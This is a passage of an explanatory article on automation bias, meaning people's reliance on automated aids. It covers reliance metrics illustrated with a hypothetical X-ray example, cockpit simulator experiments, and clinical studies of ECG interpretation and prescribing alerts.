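# Automation bias with generative assistants and with earlier decision-support tools

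## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated aid to rely on its output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Psychologists first measured it in pilots, and later researchers studied doctors, radiologists and drivers. Most recently, researchers have looked for it in people who use generative assistants, which use large language models to write open-ended answers, drafts or code on request.

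A fatal car crash in 2016 illustrates automation bias. The driver of a Tesla had switched on Autopilot, which steers and brakes but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount that the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky behind it, and the collision killed the driver. Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, had tried the system a few weeks earlier and wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits, absorbed in messages and calls.

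### Omission, commission and complacency

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the term "automation bias" in studies of simulated cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). This is narrower than trusting machines too much, because a person who consults an aid and then checks the evidence has no automation bias, however much they like the aid.

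The shortcut produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the Tesla driver missed the trailer. A commission error is acting on wrong advice despite available evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues give the UK Post Office as an example of the second kind. A faulty accounting system there led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Users of the system accepted its figures despite substantial contrary evidence, choosing to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money.

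Automation bias is often confused with complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished the two in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They used "complacency" for poor monitoring, in which a person supervising an automatic process checks it less often than the job requires and so misses a failure or reacts late. They reserved "automation bias" for the use of aids that support a decision. They argued that the two overlap and that attention plays the central part in both, whereas earlier work had treated automation bias as a fault of judgement. People with several things to do move their attention away from whatever the machine appears to be handling. Since the machine usually does handle it, nothing goes wrong, and the habit grows stronger. Their account also covers a person who looks straight at a contradicting instrument but pays it too little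 attention and still follows the aid.

Later evidence fits this account only in part. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. A time limit on half of the patches did not make the experts replace right estimates with wrong ones more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier findings of automation bias in people doing a single task, who should have attention to spare. The bias there may come partly from verification cost, the usual name for the effort of checking an output compared with doing the task oneself.

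### When is it reasonable to follow a tool?

Following wrong advice can be sensible. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which a user can learn to recognise, from random errors, which they cannot. If all of a tool's errors were random, a user would get the most right answers by always following a tool that is more accurate than they are on average, and never following one that is less accurate. For example, someone who is right half the time should always follow a tool that is right 99% of the time, even though they would act on wrong advice in one case in a hundred. Following wrong advice shows automation bias when the user could have found evidence against it but did not look, or found such evidence and gave it no weight.

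Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude rather than a behavior. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is the best choice available. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence of automation bias. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong.

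What the user has to check depends on the aid. Older decision-support tools give a narrow output, such as an alert, a mark on an image, a category or a recommended dose. The absence of an alert or mark is also informative, because an unmarked image looks like an image without disease. A generative assistant produces paragraphs, and one answer can contain a dozen claims, most of them right, yet omit the one that mattered without any visible gap. The prose is often fluent whether or not the answer is correct and complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that confident wording makes automation bias more likely, which is plausible but has not yet been tested.

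Automation bias is also harder to measure with generative assistants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that their conversational form, complex text and wide range of uses complicate the older methods. Raees and Papangelis add that generated text often has no fixed right answer, whereas the established measures assume one. To use those measures on an assistant, researchers must either give people questions with known answers or split the assistant's text into claims that can each be judged right or wrong.

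### One hundred X-rays

In a hypothetical example, a doctor checks 100 wrist X-rays for broken bones. For each one, she writes down a first answer, sees a decision-support tool's answer ("fracture" or "no fracture"), and then gives a final answer. Follow-up scans later show which wrists were broken. The tool is right on 80 X-rays and wrong on 20. The doctor's first answers are right on 70.

| Tool's answer | Doctor's first answer | Films | What the doctor does next |
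|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps all 60 answers |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Switches to the tool's answer on 15, keeps her own on 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Switches to the tool's answer on 6, keeps her own on 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 answers |

Without participants' answers from before they saw the advice, the results can only be sorted into a two-by-two table by whether the advice was right or wrong and whether it was followed or rejected. Advice counts as followed if the final answer matches the tool's.

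| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 75 (appropriate reliance) | 5 (underreliance) |
| Advice wrong | 16 (overreliance) | 4 (appropriate reliance) |

Overreliance is following an aid when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance covers the table's other two cells. The table records only outcomes, not how the doctor reached them. A doctor who studied a film for five minutes and missed the break is counted in the same cell as one who never looked. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), most research on overreliance on language models also measures only outcomes, and a smaller body of work examines what users do while they interact with the model.

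**Accuracy on wrong-advice cases.** The doctor ends up right on 4 of the 20 films that the tool got wrong, or 20%. She is right on 75 of the other 80, or 94%, which gives her an overall score of 79%. The overall score is a poor guide to automation bias because most of the advice is right. Changes in an overall score can mislead for the same reason. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another, but the gain came from the trials on which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

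**Switching from right to wrong.** Medical researchers often count negative consultations, in which someone gives a right first answer and then switches to follow wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% among their pathology experts, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. The doctor's six switches are 6% of all films, 9% of her right first answers, and 60% of the ten films on which she was right and the tool was wrong, which were the only ones where such a switch could happen.

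**The two rates of appropriate reliance.** Schemmer and colleagues build that last denominator into their measures. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can say there whether the person relied on the tool or on themselves. Two rates remain:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person moves to the right answer. For the doctor it is 15 out of 20, or 75%.
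- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the right answer. For the doctor it is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

The two rates are best read together, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched on 30% of the occasions when switching would have helped and 28% of those when it would have hurt, which suggests that they mostly kept their first answers whatever the advice was. The corresponding rates for the X-ray doctor are 75% and 60%, so she tends to switch, but she is not much better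 at telling good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, under which reliance counts as appropriate only if the person with the tool outperforms both the person alone and the tool alone. The doctor narrowly fails this test because she got 79 answers right with the tool, which is more than the 70 she got alone but fewer than the 80 the tool would have got alone.

**Weight of advice.** Some tasks call for a number instead of a yes or no, and there researchers measure how far the person moves towards the tool:

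weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor first puts the chance of a fracture at 30%, the tool estimates 80%, and she settles on 60%. She has moved 30 of the 50 points towards the tool's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. They also cite a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system, in which the mean weight was about 0.54.

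The formula also works, though crudely, on yes-or-no answers, with each switch counted as one and each refusal as zero. The doctor switched on 21 of the 30 films where she and the tool first disagreed, so her average weight on those films is 0.7. On the other 70 films they agreed from the start, so the formula divides by zero and gives no value. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the formula can also give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. For example, if the first estimate is 49, the advice 50 and the final estimate 55, the weight is 6. Many researchers trim such values to between zero and one, which, according to Rosbach and colleagues, can hide the true size of the effect. A high weight doesn't prove bias, because good advice deserves a high weight. The weight becomes informative when researchers calculate it separately for wrong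 advice.

### Agreement and the unaided baseline

The doctor's final answer matches the tool's on 91 of 100 films. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this share the agreement fraction. It also uses the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the tool's answer. The doctor's switch fraction is 70%. Both measures are easy to collect, and each appears in 8 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

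Neither figure measures automation bias on its own. A colleague could follow the tool on all 80 films where it is right and reject it on 9 of the 20 where it is wrong. He would agree with it 91 times, as the doctor did, but he would get 89 films right to her 79. Part of any agreement is also coincidence. The doctor's first answers matched the tool's on 70 films before she had seen any of its output.

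The switch fraction can be almost ideal even when the doctor makes many errors. In the 30 disagreements the tool was right 20 times, so a perfect reader would have switched on 20 films. The doctor switched on 21 but still made 11 errors. Only one came from following the tool too often overall, and the other ten came from choosing the wrong films to switch on. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2024) at Northwestern University makes this distinction more formally and criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for blurring it. When the lab reanalysed an earlier experiment on human–AI teams, relying too much or too little overall accounted for only a small part of the loss in performance. If that holds widely, a safeguard that only makes people more sceptical will do little good, because they will reject right advice along with wrong.

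The unaided baseline, meaning how well comparable people do on the same cases without the aid, matters most for the wrong-advice cases. The doctor's 20% accuracy on those films partly reflects their difficulty, since a faint fracture can mislead both software and doctors. Before she saw the tool's answers, she was right on only half of these films, compared with three quarters of the rest. Of the 16 wrong answers she shares with the tool, she had already given ten by herself, and the tool's influence accounts for the other six. If her first answers had been right on only 4 of the 20 films, her final score could have been the same 20% without any influence from the tool.

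Researchers get their baseline in several ways, each with a drawback. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, participants gave a first answer before seeing the tool's, which shows exactly which answers each person changed. But someone who has thought about a case and committed to an answer is probably harder to sway than someone who sees the tool's answer from the start, so these studies may understate the bias in everyday use. A separate unaided session, like the one Rosbach and colleagues held two weeks earlier, avoids that problem. However, experts do not always give the same answer twice, so some of their changes from right to wrong would have happened without any tool. An unaided control group avoids both problems if participants are assigned at random, but it shows only a difference between averages and cannot identify the cases in which the tool changed somebody's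 mind.

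## What did experiments in simulated cockpits find?

A modern cockpit suits the study of automation bias because it gives pilots two sources of information about the same events. Computers calculate routes, monitor the engines and issue warnings, while gauges and maps show the underlying readings. In a simulator, a researcher can make the computer give wrong information while the gauges stay accurate, and see which the pilot acts on.

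### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment with professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. According to a summary in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The flights included events in which the pilots could make omission and commission errors.

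In the best-known event, the system that alerts the crew to engine trouble falsely signaled a fire. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had received a reminder that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

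*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots also remembered several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. A second simulator experiment, published in 2001, produced the same false memories. Mosier attributes them to expectation and suggests that experience can make the problem worse because it teaches pilots what they should see. The pilots may also have constructed a justification afterward. Under either explanation, people's own accounts are poor evidence of whether they checked.

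Mosier and colleagues also imposed demands for accountability on some pilots, which made no significant difference to performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This second result comes from a post hoc analysis, and feeling accountable was not randomly assigned, so careful pilots may simply be more likely both to check and to feel responsible.

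### Eighty students, with and without an aid

The results for the false fire warning can be interpreted without a control group, since hardly any pilot would otherwise shut down an engine that every instrument showed to be healthy. Omission errors have to be compared with an unaided baseline, because a pilot might have missed the same event without a computer. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this possibility directly.

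Skitka's team recruited 80 undergraduates, gave half of them an automated aid and sat each one at a desktop computer. The task that needed the most attention was using a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol of the aircraft. Participants also followed the aircraft across a map and pressed a button each time it passed a coloured marker, as if radioing their position. They also watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when one entered its red zone, or a reset button when three did so together. If a participant didn't respond, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who looked away for too long could miss the event.

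The markers and gauges produced 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. For the aided group, a panel in the corner of the screen announced events and displayed instructions for responding. It was right on 88 events. On six it displayed nothing, and on the other six its instructions contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka's team told the aided participants that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that their other instruments were always accurate. When the aid and the instruments disagreed, the correct response was to follow the instruments.

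| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 right | 71.85 right |
| Aid displayed nothing | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 3.92 directives followed | No directive to follow |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 right | 83.68 right |

Aided participants missed 41% of the unannounced events, while unaided participants missed 3% of the same events. The omission errors therefore came from having the aid, not from general inattention. Aided participants also followed 65% of the wrong directives. Only one participant followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed all of them. The aided group still got about five more events right overall, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events where it was right.

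These percentages come from the means in the table. A later passage in the report gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%. The means are more reliable because the aided group's results add up to the reported total of 88.67 only if the figure is 2.44. The means also match the error rates of 41%, 65% and 3% that Aviation Today took from the 1999 journal version.

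Scoring was more lenient on the six unannounced events than elsewhere, because any button press, even of the wrong button, counted as noticing the event. That probably explains why the unaided group "caught" 97% of them but got only 82% of the 88 ordinary events right. The same rule applied to both groups, so the comparison between them is still valid. The unaided group's total, however, adds up only if it scored six out of six on the events where the aid misled the other group. Those six points look like an automatic credit. If they were, the aid's overall advantage was slightly larger than the totals suggest.

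On average, the students estimated that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66. However, the students answered the questionnaire after the task, so they may have been describing what they had just done. The result for pilots who felt accountable is similar and has the same weakness.

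The experiment gives only limited support to the attention account that Parasuraman and Manzey later proposed. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have done better at tracking, the other main task. Their tracking did not improve significantly, and the aided group found the work as difficult as the unaided group did.

### Did people fail to look, or look and discount?

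A person who follows a wrong directive may have missed what the gauges showed, or seen it and discounted it. Making the gauges more prominent is a safeguard against the first error but may not prevent the second. Skitka ran three studies to separate the two explanations, using written scenarios instead of a simulator.

In the first experiment, 70 students imagined they were flying a twin-engine plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer, the stated reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport varied. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The reliabilities were balanced between the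 two sources, so a general preference for the computer would have pushed the average score above zero.

The average leaning was 0.01. Individual students clustered on both sides of zero, but their leanings cancelled out. Where one source was more reliable, the vast majority of students went with it. The average was −0.01 among 69 students in a scenario about a car with a possible engine fault, and 0.04 among 61 students in one about an overheating nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people do not discount gauges when they have the readings in front of them, and that commission errors in the simulator must therefore come from not looking at them.

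The car and reactor scenarios also showed a preference for action over inaction. In the reactor scenario, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other that all was well. Students followed the source that indicated a shutdown in a little over two-thirds of their choices, whether it was the computer or the gauges. This complicates the results of the simulator experiments, where the aid's directives always called for an action and the gauges usually implied that none was needed. Some of the students' commission errors and some of the pilots' engine shutdowns may reflect a preference for acting when in doubt, which a gauge could have triggered just as well.

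Skitka drew the conclusion about how people look for evidence by ruling out other explanations. The scenario studies show that people weigh contrary evidence sensibly when they are given it, told how reliable it is and have nothing else to do. People in a simulator have to find the evidence while busy, which the scenario studies did not observe.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, an automated aid named the cause. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings, but they had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers could record which ones they opened. The first time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 participants followed it. Seven of them had not completed the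 necessary checks, as Skitka's explanation would predict. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

The time participants spent on each reading suggests what happened to the eleven. Participants who caught the mistake slowed down sharply when a reading did not fit the diagnosis. Those who opened contradictory readings but missed the mistake spent no longer on them than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people kept making the checks they had learned in training but stopped taking in the results.

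A second experiment, with 88 students, tested that interpretation. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. The results pointed to three sources of commission errors. Some participants had not finished checking, some had opened the readings without taking them in, and some could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway. Skitka was right that failures of attention matter, but her scenarios missed cases where people knew about contradictory readings and discounted them. Because people can open readings without taking them in, researchers who rely on click records can overestimate how carefully participants checked.

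Pilots who notice a conflict tend to investigate it. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, pilots given contradictory indications took longer to reach a diagnosis, consulted more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

### From the simulator to the airline

Skitka's students had two five-minute practice trials, worked alone for course credit and risked nothing by making a mistake. Their experiment is good evidence that an aid can cause people to miss events they would otherwise catch, but poor evidence of how often airline crews do so. Some differences between the two settings would make the students miss more events than crews, and others would make them miss fewer.

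Crews have years of training, follow set procedures and fly in pairs, which should reduce errors, but training did not stop the professional pilots from shutting down a healthy engine, and in a further experiment by Skitka pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. The aid's error rate is a reason to expect more errors in real cockpits than in the experiment. It failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than an airline would tolerate, and failures keep people alert. In the second life-support experiment, participants who met a wrong diagnosis at the start later checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. A crew that has not seen its computer make a mistake for years is more like the participants who had not met an early error. Real gauges can also fail, so it is sometimes reasonable for a pilot to trust the computer over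 a gauge, which it never was for students in Skitka's experiment.

Some experiments compared pilots with different levels of automation. Aviation Today mentions one in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. Manzey and colleagues describe another, by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), on ice building up in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, and an aid told the pilots which they had. Pilots made more correct decisions with accurate information than they did unaided. With inaccurate information they did worse than unaided, mainly because they followed the aid although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop was larger when the aid also recommended what to do. These results show the same pattern in trained pilots as Skitka's first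 experiment.

Accidents offer a rougher check than experiments. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains several miles short of Strasbourg airport in France. According to the analysis that Mosier quotes, the crew probably meant to make an automatic approach at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the autopilot seems to have been in a different mode, in which "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep as intended. The aircraft came down at almost exactly that rate. Mosier treats the crash as a failure to notice that one part of the cockpit's information conflicted with the rest, and adds that the two settings look very similar.

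The crash confirms that professionals can overlook such a mismatch, with fatal results. The automation did what the crew had told it to do, so this was not a case of wrong advice. It is closer to complacency, though the confusing display is at least as good an explanation. One accident is also not enough to estimate how common the problem is, because nobody counts the flights on which a crew makes the same slip and catches it.

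Incident reports cover many more flights and give a more favourable picture. Mosier cites her 2004 study with Jacobson of pilots' reports of in-flight problems. When the problem involved equipment, pilots were more likely to describe checking one indicator against another before settling on a diagnosis. But those descriptions rely on the pilots' memories, and the pilots in the simulator had sincerely described indicators that were never there.

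## How did clinicians respond to errors by decision-support software?

Doctors, nurses and medical students followed wrong output from decision-support software in a series of experiments, and participants in one of them could have checked it in a reference work built into the software. This suggests that automation bias doesn't come only from having too much to watch, as in a cockpit. A doctor reading an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, doesn't have to steer anything at the same time and can usually take as long as necessary.

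### Seventy-four studies, four of them comparable

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) contains the fullest version of a systematic review that Goddard also published with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. They kept 74 of 13,821 papers. About 30 of the 74 came from health care, and nearly half of those were on computer-aided detection. Most of the other papers came from aviation. Most of the researchers reported automation bias in passing rather than setting out to study it, and they rarely stated how often the software was right.

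Only four studies, all in health care, were similar enough to pool. Clinicians who worked with wrong computer output made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) for those who worked without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. This is a relative increase, not the share of wrong advice that clinicians followed. The cases were hard enough that clinicians would have made about 42 wrong decisions in 100 anyway, and the software added about 12 more.

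The interval is probably too narrow, because one of the four studies got its 360 readings from 30 doctors and the standard calculation treats each reading as if it came from a different doctor. Another study compared how well nurses caught errors in drug infusions with handwritten orders and with computer-generated ones, which are not quite advice. But that study had only 13% of the weight, and the risk ratios in all four were between 1.19 and 1.57.

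Four other studies in the review supplied the range of 6% to 11% for negative consultations. In Friedman (1999), in 12% of cases doctors reached the right diagnosis after consulting the software when they had missed it before, and in 6% they lost it. In Westbrook (2005), the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases. If that 7% is a share of all answers, they gave up about a quarter of the right answers they had started with.

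None of these four studies had a control group, so nobody knows how many clinicians would have changed their minds without the software. The highest figure, 11%, comes from a study by McKibbon (2006) in which doctors chose their own electronic references. Some of these doctors may have switched to a wrong answer because they searched poorly, not because they trusted a tool too much.

Goddard and her co-authors also collected factors that seemed to raise or lower the bias. Eight papers dealt with experience. Less experienced users generally followed more wrong advice but also tended to gain the most from the tools. In Dreiseitl and Binder's (2005) study of skin lesions, doctors were more likely to accept the software's suggestion when unsure of their own diagnosis. Berner (2003) found that doctors changed their answers more often when the display made the advice prominent. People relied on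 tools more appropriately when they saw an updated confidence level with each piece of advice. Results for training and accountability were mixed. Most of these findings rest on one or two studies each, and several come from aviation.

### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

Three of the four pooled studies were about electrocardiograms. Many electrocardiogram machines print a computer's interpretation along with the tracing, so researchers can easily test the effect of an error by giving some doctors a tracing with a wrong interpretation and others the same tracing alone.

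Participants in Hillson (1995) read ten short case histories, each with an electrocardiogram, and half also received the computer's reports. Where the report was wrong, 87% of those who saw it made the matching error, compared with 70% of those who did not. Tsai (2003) found a smaller difference among 30 physicians, who agreed with wrong interpretations 52% of the time when they saw them and reached the same wrong answers 43% of the time when they did not. Because so many participants made the same errors without seeing the software's output, much of the apparent deference to it reflects how difficult the electrocardiograms were to read.

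In an experiment, Southern (2009) also asked doctors what they would do for the patient. Among residents (doctors in specialist training), the error rate was 40% for the 56 who saw a wrong computer interpretation and 26% for the 49 who saw no computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation also tripled the share who recommended urgent revascularisation, an invasive procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, from 10% (5 of 49) to 30% (17 of 56). With groups of this size, the true ratio could be well above or below three, but the difference is too large to attribute to the difficulty of the tracing.

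*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, summarises a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation. This irregular heart rhythm raises the risk of stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

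The study shows that doctors miss such errors even when treating real patients, when they have every reason to be careful. It cannot show how many of the doctors' mistakes the computer caused, because some doctors would have misread the same tracings unaided. The clinicians also caught three-quarters of the false diagnoses.

### Prescribing with correct, faulty and absent alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) reported an experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student worked through nine simulated cases, each with a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. Only one medicine in each case was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

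Each student used three versions of the software. The first had no alerts, and the students knew this. The second displayed a correct alert when a student entered the unsafe medicine. The third gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and displayed a false one for a safe medicine. Students could remove a flagged medicine or override the alert by typing a reason. They could also open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

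| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students made many errors of both kinds when alerts were faulty. Without alerts, they missed about half of the unsafe medicines, so the missing alert accounts for roughly 29 percentage points of the 78% omission error rate. Hardly any students left out a safe medicine without alerts, so the false alerts caused nearly all of the commission errors.

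The benefit of correct alerts was also large. On these figures, students would miss fewer unsafe prescriptions with an alert system than without one if it flagged more than about 41% of them. This rough calculation assumes that students would behave the same way however often the alerts failed, and it leaves out the safe medicines that patients would not receive because of false alerts.

The experiment's design may have exaggerated the omission errors. The faulty version always combined a missing alert with a false one, so a student who had just removed the flagged medicine might reasonably have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. A missing alert on its own could cause fewer of these errors, but the experiment did not test that.

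### Does the bias depend on how hard it is to check?

The software recorded which drug references the students opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these records in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, excluding cases in which the software had interrupted the students. In cases where students opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were faulty and 18% when they were correct. Fewer students opened the reference for the unsafe medicine when the alerts were faulty than when there were none. Every student worked under all the conditions, in random order, so this is good evidence that the alerts themselves reduced checking.

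Students who skipped the relevant reference generally made more errors, as one would expect if checking helps. But the students chose whether to check, and those who did may have been better prescribers to begin with. With faulty alerts, 46% of students still missed the unsafe medicine after opening the reference that described the problem. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera connect this with the "looking-but-not-seeing" that Manzey's team had found in the life-support simulator. But 35% of students without alerts made the same mistake, so most of these errors probably reflect haste or trouble applying the reference to the patient, and only the remainder can be due to the alerts.

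Lyell and Coiera had offered a more general explanation in a 2017 review. According to Lyell and colleagues, automation bias had turned up in some single tasks but not others, although most human-factors researchers believed it arose only when people had several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera suggested that the deciding factor is how complex it is to verify that the tool is working properly, and that this complexity adds up across simultaneous tasks. Their idea is close to verification cost, but it concerns how much information there is to check and how the pieces interact.

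The hypothesis fits several earlier results. A doctor has to read an electrocardiogram to check a computer's interpretation of it, and the bias appears in this work even though the doctor has only one task. In Skitka's written scenarios, the gauge readings were printed next to the computer's advice, so checking took no effort, and the bias disappeared.

The prescribing experiment tested the idea more directly and did not support it. The simple cases had three medicines and the complex ones eight, along with more symptoms, test results and allergies that could make a medicine unsafe. With faulty alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine in 79% of simple cases and 75% of complex ones, and left out the wrongly flagged medicine in 69% of simple cases and 64% of complex ones. Contrary to the hypothesis, both error rates were slightly lower in complex cases, but the differences were within the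 range expected by chance. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no difference to the bias either.

The hypothesis could still be correct, for several reasons. The complex cases may not have been much harder, since students without alerts missed 46% of the unsafe medicines in simple cases and 48% in complex ones. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that both kinds of case may have exceeded a threshold of complexity above which the bias appears in full. That is possible, but since nobody has located the threshold, it could explain almost any result. A simpler objection is that the false alerts didn't test the hypothesis, because checking one meant opening a single page on a single medicine, whether the list had three medicines or eight.

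The omission errors are a fairer test, because finding an unflagged problem can mean checking the whole list. Students spent 34% of their time on references in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. The typical complex case took about twice as long, so they spent roughly a minute on references in both, but simple cases had three medicines and complex cases had eight. Students did check each medicine less when there were more to check, as the hypothesis predicts, but they did not miss more errors as a result.

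According to Lyell and colleagues, a later prescribing experiment with general practitioners by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had similar results. The doctors were less accurate on the harder cases before they saw any advice, which shows that those cases were in fact harder for them, but difficulty did not affect how often they accepted wrong advice. Difficulty differs from verification complexity, but a doctor who finds a case hard will usually find the advice hard to check too. Verification complexity may help explain which tasks produce automation bias, but there is little evidence so far that the bias grows steadily as checking becomes more complex.

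### Overridden alerts

Complaints about alerts in hospitals usually concern too little reliance on them, rather than too much. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera note that clinicians frequently override medication alerts. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which students followed nearly two-thirds of false alerts.

A count of overrides does not measure underreliance, because overriding a false or trivial alert is the right thing to do. The student experiment allows a better comparison, since it recorded overrides of correct and false alerts separately. Students overrode 8% of the correct alerts and roughly a third of the false ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Those who overrode false alerts commonly wrote that the drug reference listed no such problem. Those who overrode correct alerts tended to write that the patient usually took the medicine, or to mention the illness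 it was for, which explained the prescription but did not address the danger in the alert.

The alerts in the experiment also differed from those on a ward. Every correct alert concerned a medicine the patient should not have had under any circumstances, so students had no stream of minor warnings to tire of. Only seven of the 120 students had previous training in electronic prescribing. Doctors who have spent years dismissing alerts would probably follow fewer false ones and override more correct ones.

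A doctor who dismisses most warnings as a nuisance could still make omission errors by assuming that the software would have flagged anything really dangerous. Goddard's review describes a distinction by Dixon (2006) between how people behave when a system signals that action is needed and how they behave when it signals that all is well. Reducing false alerts would help with dismissed warnings but might lead to more omission errors, since clinicians would have more reason to trust the absence of an alert. Lyell and colleagues raise a similar worry about accuracy in general, citing evidence that highly reliable automation makes people worse at noticing its failures.

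### Pathologists under time pressure

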